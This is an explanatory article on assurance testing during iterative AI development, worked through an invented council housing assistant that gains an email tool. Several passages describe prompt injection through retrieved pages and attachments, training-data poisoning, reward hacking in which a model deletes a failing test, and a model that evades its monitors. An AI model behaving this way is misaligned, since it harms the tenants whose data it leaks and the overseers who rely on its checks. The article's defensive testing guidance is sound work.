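# Assurance testing during the iterative development of AI systems, and its effect on project decisions

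## What are assurance testing and iterative development?

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. Assurance testing produces this evidence. For AI systems it includes safety tests, security tests and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Iterative development means building in short cycles, where a team changes the system, looks at the result and changes it again. Companies that train AI models work this way, as do organisations that build products on those models. They can leave assurance testing until the last cycle is over, or test during the cycles, when a bad result can still change what they build or whether they continue.

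### From a test result to a claim

The boundary between "testing" and "evaluation" is not settled. The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) distinguished them in two ways in *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post introducing a testing framework for the public sector. In the first, testing covers the whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces, and evaluation covers the model inside it. In the second, testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, and assurance provides confidence that the system, or a change to it, is ready. The second distinction is more useful, because a test score supports few conclusions until someone has stated what it is evidence for.

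The following example and its figures are invented. A council builds an assistant that answers tenants' questions about housing. The assistant runs on a model from an AI company, searches official pages and writes an answer from what it finds. Some months later, the team adds an email tool so that the assistant can forward repair requests to landlords.

Suppose the council wants to claim that the assistant gives the right deadline when a tenant asks how long she has to answer an eviction notice. A housing lawyer writes 200 such questions with their correct answers, and the assistant gets all 200 right. For that score to support the claim, the team has to show that the questions resemble the ones tenants ask, that the marking was sound, and that tenants will use the same version the team tested. If the questions are a fair sample and the true error rate is p, the chance of 200 correct answers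 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The team can therefore claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the error rate is below about 1.5%, but not that it is zero. At 1,000 such questions a month, a 1.5% error rate would give 15 tenants a wrong deadline, and somebody at the council has to decide whether that is acceptable. Australian government guidance calls for this kind of calculation in *Statement 26*, which says that teams should determine the statistical significance of their test results.

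If the assistant had answered a question incorrectly, the team would have logged a finding, which is a record of the problem, its severity and who must deal with it.

### Safety and security

Safety here concerns harm that a system may cause in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking it. It is a safety failure if the assistant tells a tenant she has 28 days when the law gives her 14, because she may lose her home. Security concerns harm that an attacker causes by exploiting a weakness, or vulnerability. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that the assistant retrieves, and the model might follow them as if they came from the council. Security engineers call this prompt injection.

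AI systems give attackers many entry points. Microsoft (2026), in a post about extending its secure development process to AI, listed prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, stored memory and external interfaces. Attackers can also tamper with training data. In Microsoft's example, an attacker poisons a login model's training data so that the model accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, which then gives unauthorized access to accounts.

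The two kinds of failure call for different tests. A safety test can sample ordinary questions and count the errors, but a low average failure rate offers little reassurance against an attacker, who looks for one opening that works and uses it repeatedly. A single change, such as giving the assistant an email tool, can also raise both risks. Before the assistant has the tool, a planted instruction can at worst corrupt an answer. Once it has the tool, the instruction can make it send a tenant's personal details to a stranger. The assistant can also email the wrong landlord by mistake, even without an attacker.

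### How agile teams work

Large software projects used to follow the waterfall approach, in which the team fixes detailed requirements at the start, assumes little will change, and builds the whole thing before users try it. Testing then comes late, which can lead to costly rework and delay, according to *Assurance and approvals for agile delivery of digital services* (2026) by the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which reviews the UK government's major projects. Agile is the umbrella term for methods in which teams work in short rounds and expect the plan to change as they learn.

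Scrum is the best known of these methods. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes a team of typically ten people or fewer that works in sprints, which are fixed periods of a month or less. One person, the product owner, is accountable for the order of the product backlog, a list of everything the product still needs. At the start of a sprint, the developers choose the items they expect to finish. At the end, they show the results to stakeholders, and the backlog changes based on what everyone has learned. The next sprint then starts immediately.

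Each item also has to meet the definition of done, a formal description of the quality the product requires. An item that doesn't meet it returns to the backlog and cannot be released to users or even shown at the end-of-sprint review. The definition can include assurance tests. If the council's definition requires a pass on the eviction questions, no developer can call a change finished until the assistant has passed them. Digital.govt.nz's *Assurance guidance for Agile delivery*, written for New Zealand's public bodies, treats the definition as the key measure of quality and suggests that it may cover security and privacy assessments. The guidance also says that agile projects typically have no "test and fix" period at the end. If the team leaves a test out of its sprints, the plan may therefore have no other time for it.

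The backlog holds two kinds of work that compete for the team's time. Capability work makes the system do more, or do it better. Assurance work finds, fixes, documents or monitors safety and security risks. Scrum has no rule about how to divide time between them, so the balance depends largely on how the product owner orders the backlog.

UK government services pass through longer phases, each of which may contain several sprints. In discovery, the team researches what users need and what law, policy or technology will get in the way. In alpha, it builds prototypes. According to the government's guide *How the alpha phase works*, this phase tends to last six to eight weeks, the public should not have access, and the team should expect to throw its code away. The aim is to test the riskiest assumptions first. The Register to vote service could not have worked without a connection to the registration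 systems of more than 400 local councils, so its team spent alpha working on that connection. For the housing assistant, the riskiest assumption might be that the model will answer only from the official pages and not fill gaps with plausible guesses. A team that ends alpha without confidence in its idea can repeat the phase, go back to discovery or stop.

Real users start using the service in beta. *How the beta phase works*, a companion guide, divides this phase into a private stage, for a limited number of invited people, and a public stage, open to anyone who needs the service. The live phase follows, and the team keeps changing the service during it. Assessors check the service against the government's service standard at the end of alpha, before public beta and at the end of beta. NISTA adds that people outside the daily work may spot things the team is less likely to see.

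### How a company makes a model

The model underneath the assistant is developed in a different cycle. The company first gathers and filters data, mostly text, code and images. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in response to each prediction error. This can take months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge and skill but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

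Post-training changes that behaviour. The company trains the model on examples of good responses and then typically uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training is usually much easier to repeat than pretraining, so a company can test the result, change the examples or the scoring, and run it again.

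During training, the company saves versions of the model, called snapshots, which testers can examine while the run continues. A snapshot's results are only an early warning, because further training can add a dangerous ability or make the model less likely to refuse requests that the snapshot refused. Eventually the company picks a release candidate, the version that it will release if the remaining checks go well.

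Both cycles affect the product, so the council's assistant may behave differently when the AI company replaces its model, even if nobody at the council has changed anything.

### Why one test before launch fits badly

A single test shows how the system performed on the day of the test. The housing team may rewrite its instructions to the model on Monday, index new pages on Wednesday and receive a new model the following month. After any of these changes, the results from the 200 eviction questions may no longer hold. Microsoft says of its own process that model updates, new tools and changing agent behaviour outpace traditional review, which leaves less time for testing and for observing long-term effects.

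Output also varies when the system hasn't changed. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose the assistant misstates a particular deadline in 5% of its answers. A tester who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing the fault. Asking 20 times raises the chance to 64%, and it takes about 60 tries to reach 95%. Traditional software testers often treat one pass as conclusive, but it isn't here. Repeated testing across many versions gives a team more chances to see a rare fault and a record of whether it is becoming more common.

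Late testing also leaves little time to fix problems. By the week before launch, the council has announced a date, trained its staff and perhaps arranged to close the old phone line. Suppose a tester now discovers that any text the assistant retrieves can trigger an email. This is a flaw in the system's design, so a local patch will not remove it. The council can launch without the email tool, launch late or launch with the flaw, and it is under pressure to choose the last. If the tester had found the flaw in alpha, the team would have lost only a prototype that it meant to throw away. Outside reviews may also take time to arrange. NISTA gives a typical lead time of 12 weeks for its reviews, which is longer than a whole alpha, and concedes that this is not necessarily practical for agile work.

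The final test is still necessary, because only a test of the release candidate or the finished product covers the exact version that people will use. The problems come from relying on that test alone.

### Where testing inside the cycle came from

Software engineers faced the timing problem well before the current generation of AI. Microsoft had run its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of compulsory security practices, since 2004, and by 2008 it contained more than 80 requirements and recommendations. Sullivan, in *Agile SDL*, explained why this suited a database product released every two or three years but was unworkable for a web team with a release every two or three weeks. The agile version, which Microsoft released in November 2009, sorted the requirements by how often a team must meet them. Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Requirements* puts the most critical in every sprint, including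 automated code analysis and threat modelling of new features (working out how someone might attack them). If a team misses one, it cannot release the software, even as a preview. Other tasks, such as fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks), go into three "buckets". The team completes one task from each bucket per sprint and may leave no task undone for more than six months; Sullivan's early version had allowed a year. One-time tasks, such as choosing a security adviser, have their own deadlines. In an interview, Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009), Sullivan added that the team must fix any security bug rated above "low" and may not defer it to a later sprint. Microsoft admits that, under this scheme, some releases go out with some checks temporarily skipped.

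Safety engineers took a similar step in Norway. In *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012) compared Scrum with the software part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and proposed a variant that assessors could accept. The overall hazard analysis stays outside the sprints. Safety requirements get a separate backlog, with cross-references to the features that affect them, and each sprint ends with a safety validation, which an independent validator may attend. They expected this to shrink the final validation but had not measured whether it did. According to *SafeScrum*, a history by SINTEF, the research institute where two of them worked, certification bodies said in 2015 that they would accept the approach. In *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, Vöst and Wagner (2016) objected that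 a team with separate backlogs may schedule them differently, so that the code changes while the safety analysis lags behind. They proposed a single list in which every item carries the safety requirements it affects, with automated safety tests in every build, though they had yet to try it. In the housing project, the item "add email" would then carry a requirement such as "send a tenant's details only to an address she has confirmed", and the team could not add the tool to the assistant until they had updated the safety analysis and the new tests had passed.

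## Which tests can run at each stage of development?

The tests a team can run depend on what it has at each stage. Before anyone writes code, people can check the plan for ways that a user might come to harm or an attacker might get in. Later they can test the data, then a prototype, and eventually a version complete enough to release. The UK government's testing framework follows this order in seven phases: planning and design, data collection and preparation, model development and training, validation and verification, operational readiness, deployment, and monitoring. Boban (2025) set out the framework in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* for the Cross-Government Testing Community, a group of public-sector testers. According to CDDO, the community published a beta version in June 2025.

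Boban describes the framework as a baseline that departments can adapt. The NHS Business Services Authority, for instance, is considering its own framework based on this one, according to its *Testing AI*.

The schedule below applies the phases to the invented housing assistant. The times are rough estimates for a small team working in two-week sprints. A medical or railway system would need far longer.

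| Stage and framework phase | Input | Output | Who runs it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and hazard analysis (planning and design) | Description of the service, its users, data and tools | List of risks with owners; targets for later tests | Product owner, developers, housing lawyer, security specialist | 2–3 days, then an hour or two for each new feature |
| Data checks (data collection and preparation) | Official pages and test questions | Record of sources, gaps and errors | Developers and housing lawyer | 1 week, then minutes for each automated recheck |
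| Fast automated suite (model development) | Each change to the prompt, code, pages or model | Pass or fail report for that version | Build software; developers read the report | 10–20 minutes |
| Focused red teaming (model development) | The sprint's riskiest change | Findings and new automated tests | Two people who did not build the change | 1 day each sprint |
| Full suite (validation and verification) | A frozen release candidate | Test report with a recommendation | Test engineers and outside specialists | 2 weeks |
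| Operational acceptance test (operational readiness) | The candidate in a copy of the live environment | Evidence that staff can override, stop and restore it | Operations and security staff | 2–3 days |
| Limited pilot (validation and verification) | The candidate and about 100 invited tenants | Errors, complaints and user feedback | Housing advisers and researchers | 4–6 weeks |
| Live checks (deployment and monitoring) | Real conversations | Alerts, incident reports and new test cases | Operations staff and developers | Continuous |

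### Before there is any code

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works back to its causes. If the harm is a tenant losing her home after being given the wrong deadline, the cause could be an out-of-date official page, a search that returned a page about a different kind of tenancy, or a model that invented the date. Each cause needs a different check, so the analysis also produces the first list of tests.

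For threat modelling, the team diagrams where information enters and leaves the system and considers what an attacker could do at each point. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a document that the assistant retrieves. The team can list this attack before there is an assistant to try it on.

For this phase Boban asks for a risk register, an impact assessment, a list of legal and ethical requirements, and target values for later tests, such as a maximum error rate. Setting the targets this early helps because nobody yet has a disappointing score to defend. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* assigns the work to a multi-disciplinary team, ideally led by a named AI governance officer. If a project depends on a supplier, Boban wants assurance of the supplier to begin as early as possible too. The council could ask the AI company how much notice it gives before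 replacing a model, since this affects every later stage.

### Checking the data

When a team trains its own model, this phase concerns the training data. Boban suggests measuring missing values, wrong labels and the share of records from each group, and listing the situations the data cover. If a region or type of enquiry is missing from the data, the model may fail on it later, and the failure will be harder to trace.

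The council isn't training a model, but it still has data to check. Its developers can confirm that each official page is current and applies to the right kind of tenancy. The housing lawyer can use last year's enquiries to identify common problems and count how many pages cover each one. If she finds no pages on lodgers, the team can add one, or require the assistant to refer lodgers to an adviser and write a test for that. The test questions and the lawyer's answers to them also need checking, because an error in her answers would make a correct assistant look wrong.

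### Every change and every sprint

In the framework's development phase, Boban assumes that the team is training a model. He asks for scores on data not used in training, comparisons between groups of people, and a check for overfitting, where the model memorises its training examples. In his illustration, 99% accuracy on the training data and 85% on the validation data is a red flag. A team that only writes prompts can make a similar mistake by rewording its instructions until the assistant passes the questions the developers can see.

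After each change, the build software automatically runs a short set of tests. The council's set might contain 60 of the most serious legal questions, 20 attacks that worked on earlier versions and a check that the assistant can reach only the files it needs. These tests must be fast because developers who have to wait an hour after every edit start to bundle their edits, and a failure could then have come from any of them. Slower tests, such as asking all 200 eviction questions several times each, can run overnight.

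Red teamers look for attacks that are not yet in the automated suite. One day of red teaming per sprint is enough only if the testers concentrate on what has changed. For example, if developers used the sprint to let the assistant read documents that landlords upload, the testers should spend the day planting instructions in documents and leave tests of eviction deadlines to the automated suite. When an attack works, a developer adds it to the suite so that the tests can catch the weakness if a later change brings it back.

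### The release candidate

Formal testing begins when the team stops changing the system. The Australian Government's *Evaluate*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, defines formal testing as the phase when the system has a formal version and the results inform the decision to deploy. Agencies should test continuously before then, but the standard's detailed statements apply only to the formal phase.

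The full suite includes the tests that are too slow or expensive to run every night: human marking of long conversations, an accessibility audit, a load test, and an attempt by outside security testers to break in. Boban asks for a measure of test coverage, results for each quality the system should have, and a count of defects by severity. The test report usually ends with a recommendation to deploy the system, deploy it with conditions, or rework it. If the team cannot fix a safety or ethical problem, the people who govern the project must explicitly accept it.

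Operational readiness concerns the staff and equipment around the model. Boban lists manual overrides, an emergency stop and a way to reverse the system's decisions, and gives a measurement for each. A tester can press the stop button and time how long the assistant takes to shut down. The test can also show that the button works only during office hours because only one person has the password.

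### The pilot and the live service

In a pilot, real tenants use the system. They write in fragments, paste in half a letter or ask about their neighbour's eviction, and the test questions written by a lawyer may include nothing like this. Boban places pilots in the validation phase. The pilot is the private beta on the council's timetable, and advisers should read the conversations daily so that they can correct bad advice before a tenant acts on it.

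A pilot can still miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of showing up in a pilot of 500.

On release day, the framework calls for quick "smoke tests" of the whole service in its live environment, a completed deployment checklist and a record of who approved the launch. Monitoring then covers response times, incidents and drift, or gradual changes in the questions people ask or the answers they get. Boban also asks for scheduled retesting. In one example, a team reruns all its tests after each monthly model update, and 98% pass while staff review known, non-critical problems in the rest. He also warns that employees who rely on an AI system may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes, which a dashboard would not show. The council could check for this by adding a few wrong answers to the batch its advisers review.

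### A model in training

An AI company can test a model at four points before releasing it to the public. The times in this table are again estimates, except for the 20 business days, which come from the EU code of practice covered in the next part.

| Point | Input | Output | Who runs it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Snapshots and records of the model's training attempts | Trends and early warnings | Training and evaluation teams, mostly with automated tests | Hours for each snapshot |
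| After post-training | A nearly final model, with and without its safeguards | Estimates of what it can do and what it tends to do | Specialist evaluation teams | Days to weeks |
| Before internal use | The version that staff will use | A decision on who may use it, with what access | Alignment and security teams | Days |
| Before release | The release candidate and its safeguards | A risk assessment and a published summary | Internal teams and outside evaluators | At least 20 business days for most major risks |

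The published summary is usually a system card, a document in which a company describes a model's tests and safeguards. One of Anthropic's 2026 cards covers all four points. During training, the company monitored the model's behaviour and looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning suits this check because it already produces a record of every attempt. If reviewers find the model deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program, the company can correct the scoring before training reinforces the behaviour further.

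After post-training, testers have to distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards let it do. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A test of the underlying model's biological knowledge is therefore relevant to both products, but a test of Fable 5's extra safeguards can't be used to support claims about Mythos 5.

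Internal use can be risky even though it has fewer users than public release, because those users may connect the model to the company's own code and computers. Anthropic's card from earlier in the year includes an assessment of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) carried out before internal deployment. Once staff had the model, Anthropic gathered their reports from pilot use and ran automated checks on records of the model's activity.

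Companies also bring in outside testers before release, or publish outside testers' results alongside their own. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Testing continues after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all external traffic in which the model uses tools. This monitoring is similar to the company's internal monitoring and takes significant computing power.

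### What the EU code asks of AI companies

The main European rules on this timetable are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which expert working groups drafted under chairs including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies may sign it or otherwise show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

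The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which is risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market. It lists four such risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The duties fall on the companies that provide these models, so the chapter does not apply to the council's assistant, which is a system built on a model.

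Signatories commit to two levels of testing:

- Throughout a model's life, they run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define these by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, who has access or what tools the model can use. The evaluations may be fully automated.
- Before putting the model on the market, they complete a full assessment. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start again.

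The full assessment has stricter standards. Evaluators must try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a real attacker would, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they need enough time to test it. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable.

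After release, signatories monitor the model and give outside researchers free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They need not send an update if the model has not changed, a better model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

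Companies have a lot of discretion at the lighter level. A company that picks few trigger points will learn little before the full assessment, when the model is almost finished. The code also sets no fixed date for a full assessment before employees start to use a model, although signatories promise to use the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic partly fills this gap by assessing models before internal deployment. Some frameworks plan for more than one full evaluation. For example, a Safety and Security Framework hosted by METR (2025) defines trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations "throughout development and deployment".

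### When a result expires

A test result supports a claim only about the version tested, so the team needs an exact record of that version. For the housing assistant, the record has to cover the model, the instructions, the indexed pages, the tools and their permissions, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses. If the team records only "assistant 1.4" and someone edits the instructions on the server, the record no longer shows which instructions the team tested.

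Boban tells teams to retest whenever there is new data, a new model release or a change to the pipeline that connects the parts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a wider list for model providers. They must update their risk report if they have reason to think that something has materially undermined its argument, for example:

- further post-training, access to additional tools, or more computation for each answer
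- a new kind of use
- a serious incident or near miss, even one that involved a similar model
- better test methods, or new doubts about the old ones

If the company plans the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

The last item means that evidence can become outdated even when the model stays the same. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) shows both kinds of update. On 22 September, OpenAI added results from new versions of some alignment evaluations. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works unattended all day can fail in ways that the same model in a chat window cannot, so chat tests only partly cover it.

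Evidence that a monitor works also depends on the model it was tested on. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. A monitor's success at catching misbehaviour in the older model is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on the newer one.

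Product teams may not know that a model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on models that third parties can update without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the system it assured. The council can request a fixed model version and ask the model the same 20 questions every morning. A sudden shift in the answers would be a reason to run the full test suite.

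Repeating every test after every change would leave little time for other work, so teams need a defensible way to reuse results. The EU code lets signatories reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They may also treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one if they foresee no materially different danger, its scores on relevant benchmarks are at most negligibly higher, and nothing known about its design or safeguards suggests more risk.

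Anthropic used a comparison of this general kind in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put alignment risk at "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain. If a reference model's rating changes, the company has to review every model whose case relied on that rating. Under the EU code, a signatory whose reference model loses its safe status has six months to find another one or do the work it had skipped.

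### Keeping the safety case up to date

To see which test results a change affects, a team needs a record of what each result was for. A safety case provides that record. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

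Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, proposed a way to search such a tree. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to decide when to brake. Each factory has different corridors and speeds, so a safety case that holds in one may fail in the next. Their method has three parts:

1. Engineers turn each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurement or a logical formula that a computer can check.
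2. They label it with tags such as "braking distance", "rear agent" or "false positive", and store it in a database.
3. When something changes, they search for the relevant tags. The software highlights the affected evidence and, where it can, recalculates whether each formula still holds.

One formula covers false detections. If the camera system detects an object that isn't there, the vehicle stops suddenly, and whatever is following might hit it. Let d(t) be the gap behind the vehicle at time t, b the longest distance that the follower needs to brake, and s the longest time that the vehicle takes to stop. The safety case assumes that if d(t) ≥ b when the false detection occurs, and the combined sensors also report an object, then d(t′) > 0 at every moment t′ from t to t + s. This means that a follower at least b behind the vehicle will not hit it while it stops. If the factory buys heavier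 trolleys that brake more slowly, an engineer can search for "braking distance", find this assumption and update b.

If all the evidence still holds, the team updates the stored values and closes the task, although Cheng and colleagues suggest rerunning some tests in case the argument had gaps. If some evidence fails, the team may be able to restore it by collecting more data or improving the model. Some changes alter the argument itself. For example, if the team replaces a model that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel, the new model can fail in different ways, so people have to rework the case.

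They built a research prototype but did not measure how often a search would miss something. Missed results are the method's main weakness, because a search finds only what someone has written down and tagged.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of building a safety case into six stages that run alongside development: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written piece of the safety argument, and the team may return to any earlier stage after a bad result. Much of the work is turning broad requirements into ones that a tester can check. For a self-driving car, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension,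 than the smallest box that would contain the person.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a gap and presents a process for an entire driverless train. (MLOps automates how teams build, release and monitor machine-learning models.) Engineers test the model alone, then in a simulation, then on the real hardware and finally on a track, where it first runs in "shadow mode", collecting data without controlling the train. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before the train enters service, and engineers use data from its operation to develop the next version.

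The railway process suits the housing assistant better than AMLAS does. The council never sees the data management and model learning that AMLAS covers, and the assistant's worst risks come from the combination of model, search and tools. But Zeller and colleagues listed the hardest part of retesting, how to reuse earlier results when assessing a changed system, as an unsolved challenge. Another was how to give assessors what they need at the end of each sprint. They had also yet to build and evaluate the automated pipeline.

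DNV's *AssuranceOps* also addresses which changes require new checks and what evidence a team can reuse. DNV, which provides assurance services, proposes that teams revisit the safety case whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives. It also recommends dividing the case into modules so that a change in one does not reopen all the others. DNV expects this to avoid costly recertification, but gives no figures. How well the approach works depends on how independent the modules are. With an email tool, for example, one change can easily affect several of them.

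### The assistant gains its email tool

Suppose version 1.5 of the assistant adds the email tool but keeps version 1.4's model and official pages. The developers have added a description of the tool to the model's instructions, given the assistant permission to send messages and let it read tenants' contact details. If the team has tagged its safety case the way Cheng and colleagues suggest, it can search for the tags "instructions", "permissions", "personal data" and "retrieved text".

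| Earlier result | Status in version 1.5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official pages are current and complete | Still holds | Nobody changed the pages |
| Search finds the right page | Still holds, if the search uses the tenant's own words | If the model writes the search terms, its new instructions may alter them |
| The chat window meets accessibility rules | Holds for the old screens | The screen for confirming an email is new |
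| All 200 eviction answers were correct | Expired | The instructions changed, and the model may now offer an email when it should give a deadline |
| Planted instructions do little harm | Expired | They can now cause the assistant to send a message |
| The privacy assessment found no disclosure to outsiders | Expired | Landlords will now receive tenants' details |
| The emergency stop works in 30 seconds | Expired | Nobody has tested it with emails waiting in a queue |
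| Pilot users found the answers clear | Useful background | They never used the email tool |

The team can still use the work behind an expired result. The lawyer's 200 questions and answers are still valid, so the team only has to run the questions again and mark the new replies. The team can also reuse the old planted instructions, but the testers now have to check the outgoing messages as well as the answers.

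A tag search could easily miss the second expired result. The team may have rated planted instructions as a minor threat because the assistant could only produce text, and recorded that reason only in meeting notes. So when a system gains the ability to act, someone should reread the whole threat model, whatever the search finds.

The email tool also needs tests that had no purpose before:

- Does each message go to the landlord of the tenant who asked, including when two tenants share a surname or a building has changed hands?
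- Does it contain only the details that the repair needs?
- Can the assistant send anything before the tenant has seen the message and agreed?
- Can an instruction hidden in a page or a tenant's attachment change the recipient or the text?
- If the mail server fails halfway through, does the landlord get two requests or none?
- Does the emergency stop also hold back messages that are waiting to go?

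The developers can run most of these tests against a fake mail server that records messages without delivering them. The team can then use shadow mode, as in the railway example. For two weeks, the assistant drafts an email for every real repair request, but housing advisers write and send their own, so landlords never see the assistant's drafts. The advisers then compare the drafts with the emails they sent.

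The operational test raises another problem, because Boban asks for ways to reverse an AI system's decisions and nobody can reliably recall a sent email. The team could hold every message for ten minutes so that the tenant or an adviser can cancel it, and then test the cancel button. With that delay in place, the tool can go to a small group of pilot users, with an adviser checking their messages before they go out.

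## What faults do early tests find?

Suppose tests on the email tool find four faults in one sprint. The assistant writes to the wrong landlord when two tenants share a surname. It abandons a correct deadline when a tenant insists on a different one. An instruction hidden in an attachment can change who receives an email. And the assistant often gives bad advice when an eviction also affects a tenant's immigration status. The team might rate all four as severe, but some need much more work to fix than others.

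| Repair | Where the fault lies | Repair for the housing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Local fix | One component or setting | Look up the landlord by tenancy number instead of surname |
| Retraining | Behaviour that the model has learned | Train the model to keep to a correct answer under pressure |
| Change of architecture | The way the parts fit together | Separate the part that reads attachments from the part that sends email |
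| Narrower use | A task that nobody can make the system do reliably | Pass every case involving immigration to an adviser |

The type of repair determines who has to act. A developer can make the local fix in an afternoon. The council can't retrain a model it doesn't own, so it would have to reword its instructions, ask the AI company for a better model or switch supplier. Changing the architecture involves the whole team, and narrowing the use requires the agreement of whoever asked for the product. Retraining is also the usual repair for excessive flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, and for the kind of bias Amsterdam found in a model for screening welfare applications.

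Teams can mistake a design flaw for a local fault. For example, a developer may block one hidden instruction and record the fault as local, although a slightly different wording would still work. If a fault keeps returning in new forms, the team is probably patching a design flaw.

### Why some repairs become expensive

A local fix takes roughly as much work in month ten as in month two, but a change of architecture takes more work later. Splitting the assistant in two might take two developers a week in alpha. After the pilot it might still take them a week, but most of the test results would no longer be valid. According to the estimates in the council's schedule, repeating the full suite, the acceptance test and the pilot would take another six to nine weeks.

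Narrowing the system's use early means changing a few lines in a plan, but by the week before launch it may mean breaking a promise to tenants and finding money to bring back advisers who have moved to other work.

A team that drops immigration cases after testing a weak prototype risks giving up something useful, because the next model might handle them well. The team can avoid this by recording the limit as provisional and repeating the test on each new model.

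The cost of retraining depends on which stage of training caused the fault, and a company will rarely repeat months of pretraining to remove one unwanted behavior.

### Prompt injection as a design flaw

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it often fails to tell them apart. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team and advise designers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text could produce any output at all. If the model also has access to private information, designers should assume that it will reveal that information.

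The council could respond with a filter that looks for suspicious text in attachments. Suppose the filter stops 99% of the hidden instructions that would otherwise have worked. An attacker who plants one instruction has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 200 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also learn from their failures. A successful attack does as much damage as it would have done without the filter.

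The other response is to remove the model's permission to choose the recipient, and have ordinary code take the landlord's address from the tenancy record. The model can read only the current tenant's details and writes only the description of the repair, which the tenant approves before it is sent. A hidden instruction can still spoil the description, but it can't send anyone's details to a stranger. The filter reduces the share of attacks that succeed, while removing the permission reduces the damage from each successful attack.

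Grzelak, Olive and Pande reach the same conclusion in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper on Google's practice. They say that filtering a model's output adds a layer of safety, but that the fundamental assurance comes from the limits of the sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the model can reach. They recommend giving the model only the permissions its task requires and blocking risky or irreversible actions, such as sending email, unless the user explicitly approves them.

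Filters that apply a fixed rule, such as "allow only these kinds of formatting", provide better evidence than filters that use a second AI model to judge the first model's output. Developers can test a fixed rule on its own and get the same result every time. A second model is more flexible, but Grzelak and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to reach it through the model it judges.

Models are also becoming more resistant to prompt injection. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for these attacks. Like better filters, this progress makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't remove the flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, a memory error that caused widespread problems in software in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated it, but layers of defence now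 prevent most of the harm.

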